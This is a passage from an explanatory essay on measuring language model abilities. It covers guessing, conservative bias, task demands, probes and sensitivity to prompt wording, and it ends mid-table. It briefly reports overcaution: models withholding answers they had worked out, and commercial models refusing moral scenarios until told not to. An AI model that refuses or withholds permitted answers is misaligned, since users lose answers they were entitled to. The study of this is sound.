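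"Don't know" can also carry information about the question. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. The percentage of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half the variation in how confident the others were in their answers, with more "don't knows" going along with lower confidence. One could check whether GPT-4 similarly hedged most in its plain answers about the stories that divided human readers, such as the one about the apple pie. If so, its hedges would at least partly reflect real uncertainty in the stories. If it hedged just as often on stories that people found obvious, a general habit would be the better explanation.

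### Forcing an answer from a language model

The best-guess experiment is easy to run on a model. Researchers would ask the plain questions, ask the model to choose an answer only on those where it hedged, and compare the results with chance.

The forced choice can be put to the model in the same chat or in a new one. In the same chat, the model's earlier "it is unclear" remains in its context and may lead it to hedge again or choose arbitrarily. A new chat avoids this, but a correct answer there might not be due to the forced choice, since the model might also have answered the plain question on another try. Repeating the plain question in several new chats would show how consistently the model hedges. If it says "unclear" about a story in nine chats and correctly says "no" in six, those six answers suggest, even without a forced choice, that it can reach the right conclusion, unless it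 says "no" to everything.

Data on abstention are harder to interpret when the model isn't then made to answer. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini but got only slightly fewer answers right. The questions are open-ended, so lucky guesses should be rare. If the two models know roughly the same facts, o4-mini's extra attempts added many errors and few right answers, and GPT-5-mini knew few of the answers to the questions it skipped. Luskin and Bullock found a similarly slight gain for open-ended items. But the two models may well know different things, so making GPT-5-mini answer the questions it skipped would be a much better test.

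Cor and Sood describe a way to estimate guessing from repeated answers, which they developed for surveys without a "don't know" option. It assumes that people who know an answer always give it and don't forget it. Anyone who is right the first time and wrong the second must then have been guessing. If G is the share of respondents who guess both times and γ the probability that a guess is right, then

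share right, then wrong = γ(1 − γ)G

share wrong both times = (1 − γ)²G

Dividing the first share by the second gives γ/(1 − γ), so we can use the two shares to calculate how often guesses are correct, and then how many respondents were guessing.

The method works well on the coin-tossing model from earlier. If that model answers 100 likelihood questions in two separate chats, it should be right both times on 40, right then wrong on 20, wrong then right on 20, and wrong both times on 20. The right-then-wrong and wrong-both-times counts are equal, so γ is one half, and G is 20% divided by one quarter, or 80%. The model knew 20 answers and guessed the other 80, although it scored 60% in each chat.

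A language model that is guessing may still pick the same option every time it sees the same question, because of a preference for a word or a position. If that option happened to be correct, it would stay correct on every repeat, and the method would count the guess as knowledge. We therefore can't tell from GPT-4's unchanging answers across the sessions of the faux pas likelihood test whether it was guessing.

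### When "no relation" is the safe answer

*Conservative Bias in Large Language Models* (Aguda, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly the answers that models produce and then don't give. The study used a different task, relation extraction, in which a program reads a sentence with two marked names or other items and chooses a label for how they are connected, for instance that a person owns a company. It tested GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on sentences from REFinD, a set of passages from company reports, and TACRED, which uses news and web text.

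The models had to reason step by step, choose from a list of labels, and return "no relation" if they found no relation. Aguda and colleagues looked for what they call conservative bias, where the model's reasoning included a more suitable relation that wasn't on the list but its final answer was still "no relation". If the model gave an invented label as its final answer, they counted it as a hallucination. They report that conservative bias occurs twice as often as hallucination.

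That comparison is weak because, in the study, the rate of conservative bias is a share of the cases in which a model fell back on "no relation" as the least bad option, while the rate of hallucination is a share of all items. Multiplying the first rate by the share of items on which the model fell back makes both rates shares of all items. The table shows the results for the lower of the study's two temperature settings.

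| Model and dataset | Conservative bias, share of fallbacks | Conservative bias, share of all items | Hallucination, share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, REFinD | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4, TACRED | 8.0% | 0.1% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1, REFinD | 0.3% | 0.01% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1, TACRED | 10.8% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| Mistral, REFinD | 2.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Mistral, TACRED | 13.0% | 3.8% | 8.7% |

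Conservative bias is more common than hallucination in only three of the twelve comparisons across both temperatures. Even in the uncorrected rates, it is far from twice as common, averaging 7.0% against 6.5% for hallucination. GPT-4 fits the description of an overcautious model on REFinD, but on TACRED it invented labels far more often than it withheld them.

The study does have one advantage over the faux pas experiment. When a model writes "owner of" in its reasoning and then answers "no relation", readers can see the withheld answer in the same reply and don't have to infer it from a second question. But such replies were rare on the REFinD items, where GPT-4 looked most cautious. It fell back on "no relation" for about 60% of them, and its reasoning named a better answer in only about 1% of those cases.

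The study also cannot show whether the withheld answers were right. Aguda and colleagues used only items where, according to the answer key, none of the listed relations applied, so "no relation" was always the correct answer. They checked the suggestions against the labels GPT-4 gave for the same items when it was free to propose its own. GPT-4 itself rated about 60% of the pairs as close in meaning on REFinD and around 10% on TACRED. Such agreement shows that a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

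In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that large models gave fairly similar answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question about values, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. A forced choice in their study was therefore usually a fair guide to the model's open-ended answer. But those questions have no answer key, so the agreement can't show that a forced choice is correct.

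GPT-4's behaviour changed most when the list of labels was removed. It then proposed a relation for around 80% of the items in both datasets, although it could still reply "no relation" or "don't know". If the answer key is correct and these items contain no relation, most of the proposals were false, and removing the list had much the same effect as pressing an uninformed voter to guess. But REFinD's label is "no/other relation", which can include real relations missing from the list, so some of GPT-4's proposals may have been correct.

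It is also doubtful that conservative bias is caution. Aguda and colleagues attribute it to training against hallucination, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without that training. A model that finds "owner of" in a sentence but has no such label to choose may just be following its instructions. The likelihood question about Lisa avoids this problem because "knew" and "didn't know" cover every possibility. Recast multiple-choice items may not cover every possibility, and if the model's own answer is missing from the options, its forced choice is weak evidence of what it had worked out.

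## When the question is harder than the ability it tests

A respondent that has the ability a question is meant to measure, and isn't being cautious, can still fail the question. The wording may be confusing, or answering may require remembering, comparing or explaining things that have little to do with that ability. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands, and often argue about them because many young children fail one version of a test but pass a simpler one. If the plain faux pas question made such demands, the likelihood question may have helped GPT-4 by removing them, whether or not training had made the model cautious.

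Task demands differ from difficulty. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) explains the difference with arithmetic. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Word problems also require reading, so a child who can add may fail because of the reading. Removing a task demand should therefore give a purer measure of the ability, though not necessarily a more lenient one.

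### "Where will she look first?"

The best-known example comes from the false belief task, in which children are asked where Sally will look for an object that was moved while she was away. Most three-year-olds fail by naming the object's real location. In 1991, Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie suspected that some of these children misunderstood the question. "Where will Sally look for it?" could mean "Where should Sally look if she wants to find it?", and the real location is then the right answer. So they added the word "first" and asked where Sally would look first.

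Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006), in *Competence and performance in belief-desire reasoning across two cultures*, repeated the experiment in Iran and reprinted the original scores. In one story, Maryam wants to find her kitten. She thinks it is in the kitchen, but it is in the bathroom. Each child heard two such stories, with either the standard question or the "first" question. The percentages below are calculated from the published figures for how many children got both stories, one or neither right.

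| | Age 3, standard | Age 3, "first" | Age 4, standard | Age 4, "first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegal and Beattie, 20 children per group | 30% | 73% | 40% | 70% |
| Yazdi and colleagues, 45 to 53 per group | 14% | 51% | 52% | 79% |

The three-year-olds in the original study were three years and eight months old on average. One extra word more than doubled their score and raised it to the level of the four-year-olds' score.

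The word "first" might have hinted that Sally's first attempt would fail. Siegal and Beattie checked this in a second experiment, with 12 children per group, by adding stories in which the character's belief was true. A child who took "first" as a hint to avoid the real location would get these stories wrong. With the "first" question, the children were right 83% of the time whether the belief was true or false. With the standard question, they scored 92% on true beliefs and 42% on false ones. The faux pas likelihood test did not pair opposite items in this way until Strachan and colleagues ran their control.

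Signal detection theory can separate the new wording's effect on the children's sensitivity to what the character believed from its effect on their bias towards the real location. A child who names the empty location scores a hit if the belief is false and a false alarm if it is true. With the log-linear correction, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.0 to 1.7, and bias (c) falls from about 0.7 to 0. The extra word seems to have removed the bias, and it may also have made the children more sensitive to the character's belief. Twelve children per group are too few to establish either change, although the Iranian repeat of this experiment gave similar results.

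Yazdi and colleagues explain the effect differently from Siegal and Beattie. They argue that even young children can represent a false belief, but assume by default that beliefs are true and have to suppress that assumption. The word "first" draws attention to the place where Sally believes the object is, so there is less to suppress. They cite studies of a version in which the character wants to avoid the object. Four-year-olds who pass the usual test struggle with this version, and children don't reliably pass it until about six. Misunderstanding the question can't easily explain that, because the children understood the same question in the easier story.

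The likelihood question may have helped GPT-4 by making clear that the asker wanted a judgment of probability, in which case the model may already have had the answer. But the question also contains the right answer, "didn't know," so GPT-4 may only have recognized an explanation that it would not have produced alone.

### Whether an easier question reveals an ability

Better scores on a simplified test don't show whether a child had the ability all along. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of false belief to find out. They set three requirements for the claim that task demands hide an early ability. A simpler task should help younger children more than older ones. It should raise the younger children above chance, which was 50% in nearly all the studies. The gain should also extend beyond children who were about to pass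 the usual test.

Age had a large effect. Children of two and a half were wrong more than 80% of the time, and children reached 50% at about three years and eight months. Four changes to the task also helped:

- telling the child that someone moved the object to trick the character
- having the child help to move it
- removing the object altogether before asking the question
- stating or picturing what the character believed

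Each change would raise a score of 50% to between 66% and 68%. But the changes helped younger and older children about equally. Even a statistical model that combined the best versions of the task predicted scores reliably above chance only for children aged about three years and four months or older. Wording such as "look first" helped only the older children. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief really does change between the ages of two and a half and five.

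Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the meta-analysis was useful as a method but brought no theoretical progress on the mechanisms behind theory of mind. Yazdi and colleagues disputed its finding about "look first". The meta-analysis included only studies collected by January 1998 and missed several later ones. Yazdi's team found no evidence in Iran that the wording helped older children more. In Britain, they asked the same children both what Sally thought and where she would look first. Among 22 children averaging three years and three months, 14% passed the question about her thoughts and 55% passed the one with "first". Ten passed only the "first" question, and none passed only the other.

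A score of 55% is still about what guessing would produce, and Wellman and colleagues would not count it as understanding. Yazdi and colleagues answer that the children weren't guessing before, since they consistently made the same error, and that nobody has explained why a clearer question should make them start guessing. Their Iranian data support them more than they point out. Of the 45 three-year-olds who heard "first", 17 got both stories right, 12 got one right and 16 got neither. If all of them had been guessing, the expected numbers would be about 11, 23 and 11. A preference for one room can't explain the difference either, because the kitten and the puppy were in opposite rooms, so a child who always said "kitchen" would have got exactly one story right. Apparently some of these children answered according to the character's belief in both stories, while others answered according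 to reality in both.

An average near chance can therefore hide two groups of respondents, and a model's average could similarly hide differences between stories. Repeating each item and scoring each story separately would show whether a model that gets half the likelihood questions right is guessing on all of them or reliably solving half.

### Larger gaps in smaller models

Hu and Frank asked whether task demands affect weaker language models most, just as many psychologists believe they affect younger children most. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All were base models, which have had no further training as assistants, so the training that might have made GPT-4 cautious can't explain the results.

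For each of four abilities, they compared a method with high demands and one with low demands.

| Ability | Example | High demands | Low demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | The model writes the missing digits | Researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to a set of possible answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat? | The model writes an answer | Researchers compare the probability of the right answer ($1.50) with that of the tempting wrong one ($3) |
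| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Researchers ask which word is most likely to come next and read the probability of the right word | They read the probability of that word directly after the passage, without asking |
| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | The model answers which sentence is more correct | Researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

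The low-demand methods generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The link between gap and model size was statistically significant for every ability except reflective reasoning, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046). Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the model succeeded earlier in training when tested with the low-demand method.

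The evidence is weaker when the comparison is between writing an answer and choosing one from a list. A model with no ability will almost never write the right digits, but it will sometimes pick them by chance. Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose such a model writes the right answer 1% of the time and picks it from two options 50% of the time. Its gap is 4.6, while a good model that writes the right answer 80% of the time and picks it 90% of the time has a gap of only 0.8. The weaker model has the larger gap even though it has no hidden ability.

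Word prediction and grammar don't have this problem, because the word prediction test uses no list of options and guessing on the grammar test gives 50% under both methods. Word prediction is the most convincing case, since its relationship with size was also much stronger than grammar's.

The reflective problems illustrate another danger. Larger models did worse on them because they gave the tempting wrong answer a much higher probability than the correct one. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave much higher probabilities to odd answers that were neither. The forced choice left those odd answers out, so small models got credit for a success that had little to do with seeing through the trick. A likelihood question could have the same problem if it omits the explanation that the model gives the highest probability.

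These results are dated, since Hu and Frank ran the tests in March 2024 and their largest model was Llama-2 70B. If the gap keeps narrowing as models improve, it should be small in current models on tasks this simple, though it may reappear on harder ones. In Hasan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of probability words, even the best models did much worse when the researchers negated questions about the same inferences, so task demands still seem to lower strong models' scores.

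GPT-4 was much more capable than the models in Hu and Frank's experiment, so their trend gives less reason to blame task demands for its non-committal answers than for a small open model's. The trend also suggests that a likelihood question could be a poor test for small models, because understanding the comparison is itself a demand. A small model might do worse on the new wording even if it can make the inference about Lisa.

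### The dispute over grammatical sentences

Linguists have had a very similar argument about grammar. It matters to them because many assume that language models only copy patterns of usage, so we can't learn anything from them about the knowledge behind human language. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) argues that it may be too early to dismiss them for this reason.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three models whether sentences were grammatical. The models were often wrong, gave unstable answers and tended to answer "yes". In 2024, Hu and another group of colleagues used the same materials to build pairs of sentences, one grammatical and the other ungrammatical but as similar as possible. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences instead of asking the models a question. By this measure, the models largely matched human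 judgments.

Both results can be right, because the second group replaced stated judgments with probabilities and also replaced single sentences with pairs. Each pair is a choice between two alternatives, so the yes-bias that lowers a model's score on single sentences cancels out.

Hu and Frank's grammar test used pairs of sentences both when questioning models and when comparing probabilities, which helps separate the effect of asking a question from the effect of showing one sentence at a time. For the questions, they showed a model both sentences, asked which was more grammatically correct, and repeated the question with the order reversed. The Pythia and OLMo models scored no better than chance when asked, but generally did better when the researchers compared probabilities. A yes-bias can't explain all the poor results from questioning models, because this question has no yes-or-no answer.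 At least in weak models, answering a question about two sentences is harder than giving the grammatical one a higher probability.

A defender of the original study can fairly object that measuring a model's probabilities holds it to a different standard from the people in the comparison, who had to judge the sentences. If the claim is that a model can judge grammar as a person can, the model should have to answer the same question. The objection is weaker against the more modest claim that the model has learned the difference between the sentences, since a measure that works only on models can still show that.

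The faux pas experiment has the same imbalance. People answered the plain question about the 15 stories, while GPT-4 got a second attempt with the likelihood question. Its perfect score on that question is evidence about GPT-4, but it can't be fairly compared with the human score on the plain question. Some people who gave the "wrong" answer about the apple pie might also have changed their answer if asked which possibility was likelier.

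### Two things called likelihood

The probabilities in the grammar studies are not the probabilities that a likelihood question asks about. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or more exactly to each possible next chunk of text. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × ...

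This is the string probability. If the four words of "The cats annoy Tim" had probabilities of 0.05, 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.0001, the sentence would have a probability of one in a trillion. The figure is tiny because the probability is spread over so many possible sentences, and it isn't evidence that the cats don't annoy Tim. Longer sentences and sentences with rarer words usually have lower probabilities, so researchers compare sentences that differ by only a word or an ending.

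A string probability measures how likely a piece of text is, so it can differ widely from the answer to a likelihood question, which is about how likely an event is. If a short story opens with a poor man buying a lottery ticket, he may well go on to win, because authors rarely bother to describe losing tickets. A model that has learned this would be right to give "he won" a fairly high probability as the next sentence, and also right to give a very low figure when asked how likely a real ticket is to win.

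A model's answer to a question can also disagree with its directly measured probabilities when both concern the same thing. In Hu and Frank's word prediction test, one passage describes a breakfast outdoors where even the water was so good that it "almost made up for the lack of" something, and the missing word is "coffee". The probability the model gives "coffee" right after the passage directly measures what it predicts. Under the high-demand method, the model receives the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?", then the passage, then the label "Prediction:", so it has to predict what follows the label instead of what follows the passage.

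This procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will look up its earlier prediction and report it. The model has to interpret the question, work out what would complete the passage and give that word in a new position. Hu and Levy made this argument in 2023, after comparing models' answers with direct measurements, using several prompts in English and Chinese. They concluded that the answers can't replace the measurements. Training on many questions and answers can teach a model to bring the two closer together.

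Three different figures could therefore describe what a model makes of the curtains story:

- the probability that it starts its reply to the plain question with "No" rather than "Yes"
- its stated choice between "knew" and "didn't know"
- a percentage that it gives when asked how likely it is that Lisa knew

Only the last two are judgments about Lisa, and Strachan and colleagues measured only the stated choice. But the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" could be very useful for testing caution, because they come from the plain question. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to replies that begin "It is unclear", 0.09 to "No" and 0.01 to "Yes". It will nearly always hedge, yet it makes "No" nine times as probable as "Yes". So something favors the right answer even while the model hedges, though this doesn't mean the model is 90% sure that Lisa didn't know.

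The extra probability for "No" might reflect only a general preference for that word, so the test would also need stories in which the speaker did know. The ratio should reverse for those. Passing would show that a model is sensitive to the story under the plain wording, which is the evidence missing from the 2024 study. Strachan and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's probabilities. They could have run this test on LLaMA2-70B, but the results would have shown little because that model almost always answered "no" outright. Newer open models that hedge on faux pas stories would be better subjects.

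### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Researchers can also look for an answer in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing the next word. They usually train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from those numbers. If a probe can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the numbers contain information that distinguishes them.

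In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), He, Nie and colleagues compared probes, string probabilities and stated judgments. They tested base and chat versions of three small open models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B, on sentence pairs in English, Chinese and German. Some pairs differed in grammar, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". Others differed in meaning, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

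Probes scored highest, string probabilities came next and stated judgments came last. On sentence structure, the probes reached 97%, while the models averaged only 56.1% when asked which sentence was better. Further training as a chat model hardly changed the probe scores. It clearly improved the stated judgments about grammar but only slightly improved those about meaning.

This supports part of the caution hypothesis, because it shows that later training can change a model's answers without much change in the information behind them. But chat training brought the models' stated judgments about grammar closer to what the probes found, whereas the hypothesis requires that it made GPT-4 withhold answers. He and colleagues also didn't test questions about other people's knowledge or allow non-committal answers.

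The gap between 97% and 56.1% also overstates how much information the models had but didn't express in their answers. The probe learns which differences matter from labelled examples, while the model answers the question without that help. He and colleagues tried to correct for what the probe learns by itself. They trained it on random numbers instead of the model's activity and lowered the final score if it still did better than 50%. For example, a raw score of 95% would fall to 76% if the probe reached 60% on random numbers. This is a sensible check on shortcuts in the data, but it can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The scores also come from different tasks, since the probe classifies single sentences and the other methods compare two.

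Laubrock's 2026 study of texts by people and AI is a more recent example. The models' probabilities often held information that their written answers lacked. But some models ranked the texts backwards, so reading the probabilities doesn't always give a better answer than the one the model wrote.

Psychologists disagree about how to interpret a similar gap in children. Infants seem to expect people to act on false beliefs years before they can answer questions about those beliefs. According to the processing-load account, which Scott and Roby (2015) tested in *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, infants can already represent beliefs, but whether they show it depends on the demands of the task. Perner and Roessler (2012) argue instead, in *From infants’ to children's appreciation of belief*, that infants have unconscious knowledge of how people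 regularly behave, which lets them expect what will happen without judging that it will.

If a model makes "No" more probable than "Yes" but replies that the story is unclear, it may have worked out that Lisa didn't know and failed to say so. Or it may be following the crude rule suspected in LLaMA2-70B, that people who say something unkind didn't know. Researchers could tell these apart by keeping Lisa's insult but having Jill tell her about the new curtains that morning. A model that relied on the rule would still favor "No".

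## How far accuracy moves with wording alone

GPT-4's score on the faux pas stories rose by about 40 points when Strachan and colleagues asked the likelihood question. Caution, response bias and task demands would each explain such a rise by something specific about the new wording. But scores can also change when a question's wording or layout changes and its content doesn't, even if there is no reason to expect the new version to be easier. This is called format sensitivity. A gain from rewording a question means little unless it is larger than the spread in scores across equivalent wordings.

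*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several early studies in which accuracy varied widely with the prompt. Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored only 9% on the worst. The larger Llama 2 models were no steadier than the small ones, with a standard deviation across prompts of 13 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and nearly 16 for the 70-billion one.

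Those gaps are extremes, and rewording usually changes accuracy less. But the gaps were measured in models of the same generation as those in the faux pas experiment.

### Averaging over question forms

One response to the problem is to ask every question in several forms and average the answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this with 28 models and 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In about half the scenarios the answer was obvious, as when a driver must decide whether to stop for a pedestrian. The researchers used three question templates and put the two actions in both orders, giving six forms of each question.

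For each form z, they sampled several replies and counted how often the model chose action a. They then averaged over all the forms, Z:

p(a | Z) = Σ p(a | z) × p(z)

Here p(z) is the weight given to each form, one sixth. The result is the chance that the model picks the action when the form of the question is chosen at random.

An average of 50% could mean that the model is torn under every wording, or that it is certain each time but changes its mind with the wording. Scherrer and colleagues therefore added a measure of consistency:

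consistency = 1 − (1/|Z|) × Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they match. Each p_z is the model's split between the two actions under one form, and p̄ is the average split. With base-2 logarithms, the measure runs from 0 to 1 for two options.

The table shows both measures for three imaginary models answering the likelihood question about Lisa. "Didn't know" comes first in half the forms and last in the other half.

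| Model | Says "didn't know" when it comes first | Says "didn't know" when it comes last | Average | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Leans the right way, but order matters | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.60 |

The third model scores roughly 0.6, the threshold Scherrer and colleagues used for calling a model consistent. This threshold seems lenient, since the model's preferred answer changes with the order of the options.

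Most of the 28 models chose the sensible action in the obvious cases. Three small OpenAI models did not do so reliably, because their answers changed with the order of the actions and with the template, even though they answered each form of the question with certainty. The researchers admit that such models are hard to interpret, since they seem to hold a definite view but that view depends on how the question is asked.

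Scherrer and colleagues left out invalid answers, and entered 50% if a model gave no valid answer to a scenario under a given template. A model that always declines therefore gets the same average as one that chooses at random, which makes the method less useful for studying caution. The researchers also found that some commercial models refused a few scenarios, but answered when given a simple instruction not to refuse.

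### Agreement bias

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. This agreement bias, also called acquiescence bias, adds roughly 10% to agreement by one estimate. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in five models by putting 7,595 questions about legal texts in five ways:

- **Neutral:** "What kind of clause is this?", with "Valid" or "Void" as the permitted answers
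- **Yes/no:** "Is this clause valid?"
- **Agreement:** "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- **Negated agreement:** "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- **Disagreement:** "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

Seven of the nine tasks were in English, one was in German and one was in Polish. In English, the models showed the opposite of agreement bias. Changing the neutral question to a yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. GPT-4o gave 1,265 such answers to the neutral question and 2,145 to the yes/no version. The wording also affected answers in German and Polish, but without a clear pattern.

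Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Compared with the neutral wording, the results support this well for the agreement question, but the evidence from the disagreement question is doubtful. In the disagreement question, "no" means that the clause is valid, so a consistent model should answer "no" as often as it chose "Valid" under the neutral wording. GPT-4o chose "Valid" 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied.

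Every rewording in English made the models less likely to endorse the first option. The neutral question always listed that option first, so a preference for whichever option comes first could have inflated the neutral figures.

A tendency to answer "no" can't explain GPT-4's low score on the plain faux pas question, because "no" was the right answer. Models also don't all lean the same way, as Hasan and colleagues found with probability words.

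Braun's counts of right and wrong answers also show how much the wording changed accuracy. The table combines the seven English tasks, about 3,400 questions.

| Model | Neutral | Yes/no | Agreement | Negated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59% | 74% | 72% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 82% |
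| GPT-4o | 68% | 81% | 82% | 81% |

Each model's accuracy differs by at most five or six points across the three wordings that call for "yes" or "no". But replacing two named options with a yes/no question raised four of the five scores by 12 to 22 points. The likelihood question makes the reverse change, from yes/no to two named options, which makes it harder to attribute a gain of that size to caution.

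Some of the neutral questions didn't fit their items well, though. In the second-largest task, the model had to answer "Cap" or "Uncapped" to say whether a contract clause capped someone's liability. Neither answer fits a clause about something else, and GPT-4o answered "Cap" for nearly all such clauses. Two wordings that look equivalent to a researcher may not be equivalent for every item.

### A property of models or of the marking

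A score can also change because the scoring method fails under some wordings. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored the open models with a common method, which counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

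The two methods differ in what they measure as well as in strictness, since one uses the probability of an option and the other uses a written answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) isolate the effect of marking more cleanly in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They asked five small open models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, then scored only the first character of each reply. Accuracy averaged 14%, because a reply that opens with "Let's" or "The" doesn't begin with the letter of an option. Accuracy was 76% when a program searched the same replies for the final answer, and 81% when the models had to add a final letter to their reasoning, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the marking.

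Even without that prompt, the gap between the best and worst wordings on ARC-Challenge ranged from 5 to 57 points across ten small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee still scored answers by the first character, so these gaps may partly reflect the scoring rather than the models' sensitivity to wording. The widest gap came from a model trained to reason at length, and this scoring handles such models badly.

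Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brittlebench* that sensitivity to wording is a property of the models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. Typos, spacing changes and other edits to words lowered accuracy by as much as 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Letting Claude reason before answering made it more accurate, but reduced the average drop only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

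The two sides disagree less about paraphrases than their papers' titles suggest. In *Brittlebench*, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst paraphrase averaged 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.5 and 3.2 for the open models, but 5.7 for GPT-5. The larger losses came mostly from damaged text or stray characters, which likelihood questions don't contain.

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark every time, and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, 52% did.

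In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues measure the effect of wording by splitting the variance of right and wrong answers into a part due to the questions and a part due to their wording. For example, a model might be always right on 60 of 100 questions, always wrong on 20, and right under half the wordings on the other 20. It would score about 70% under any wording, and the total variance would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 20 unstable questions would contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so wording would account for about 24% of the variance. *Brittlebench* reports a share of more than 25% for the commercial models and around half for most open ones. Because each model answered each version only once, these shares also include any randomness in its replies.

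Models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) rephrased the instructions given to five judge models and measured agreement between the resulting ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People following the same rephrased instructions reached 0.80. The models averaged 0.47 when rating the correctness of answers, with a range from 0.20 to 0.85, and did worse on vaguer qualities such as whether a reply was interesting.

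This weakens the claim that using a judge model settles the question, but it doesn't overturn the result for Gemma. Hua and colleagues used one set of instructions per benchmark, had the judge check only whether each answer matched the key, and found that its marks agreed closely with people's. People marked the answers in the faux pas study, and a more lenient coding hardly changed GPT-4's score, so rigid matching can't explain GPT-4's gain.

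### Current models and those of 2023

Rewording a question appears to change the accuracy of recent models much less than it did for those of 2023. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked only for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a third allowed only a single letter in reply. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Statistical tests showed that any true difference between prompts was probably under two percentage points.

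Scores that close to 100% leave little room for wording to matter. Two small models, scoring around 60%, also varied by less than two points, but their results were too noisy to rule out a larger difference. GPT-5 lost almost six points on paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, where it did little reasoning, which suggests that steady scores may depend on letting a model reason first.

Models have probably become less sensitive to wording, but it is hard to say by how much, and comparing the headline numbers exaggerates the improvement. The 76-point and 45-point gaps are extremes from tests of many formats, and some of those tests used marking that Hua and colleagues would distrust. The recent figures are averages over several benchmarks and only a few paraphrases. Even small models look fairly steady by this measure. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), rephrasing questions changed the accuracy of models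 with 1 to 12 billion parameters by no more than about 4% in either direction.

Perfect consistency is too much to expect of models, since people don't have it either. Moore and colleagues asked 81 people several paraphrases of the same questions about values and found that the large models were at least as consistent as the people.

### The best of ten wordings

A researcher who tries several wordings and reports the best one will find a gain even if none of them is better. Suppose ten equivalent wordings give scores with a standard deviation of 8 points around the model's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is a gain of about 12 points (1.54 × 8) by chance alone.

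| Wordings tried | Expected lead of the best over the average | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 9 points |
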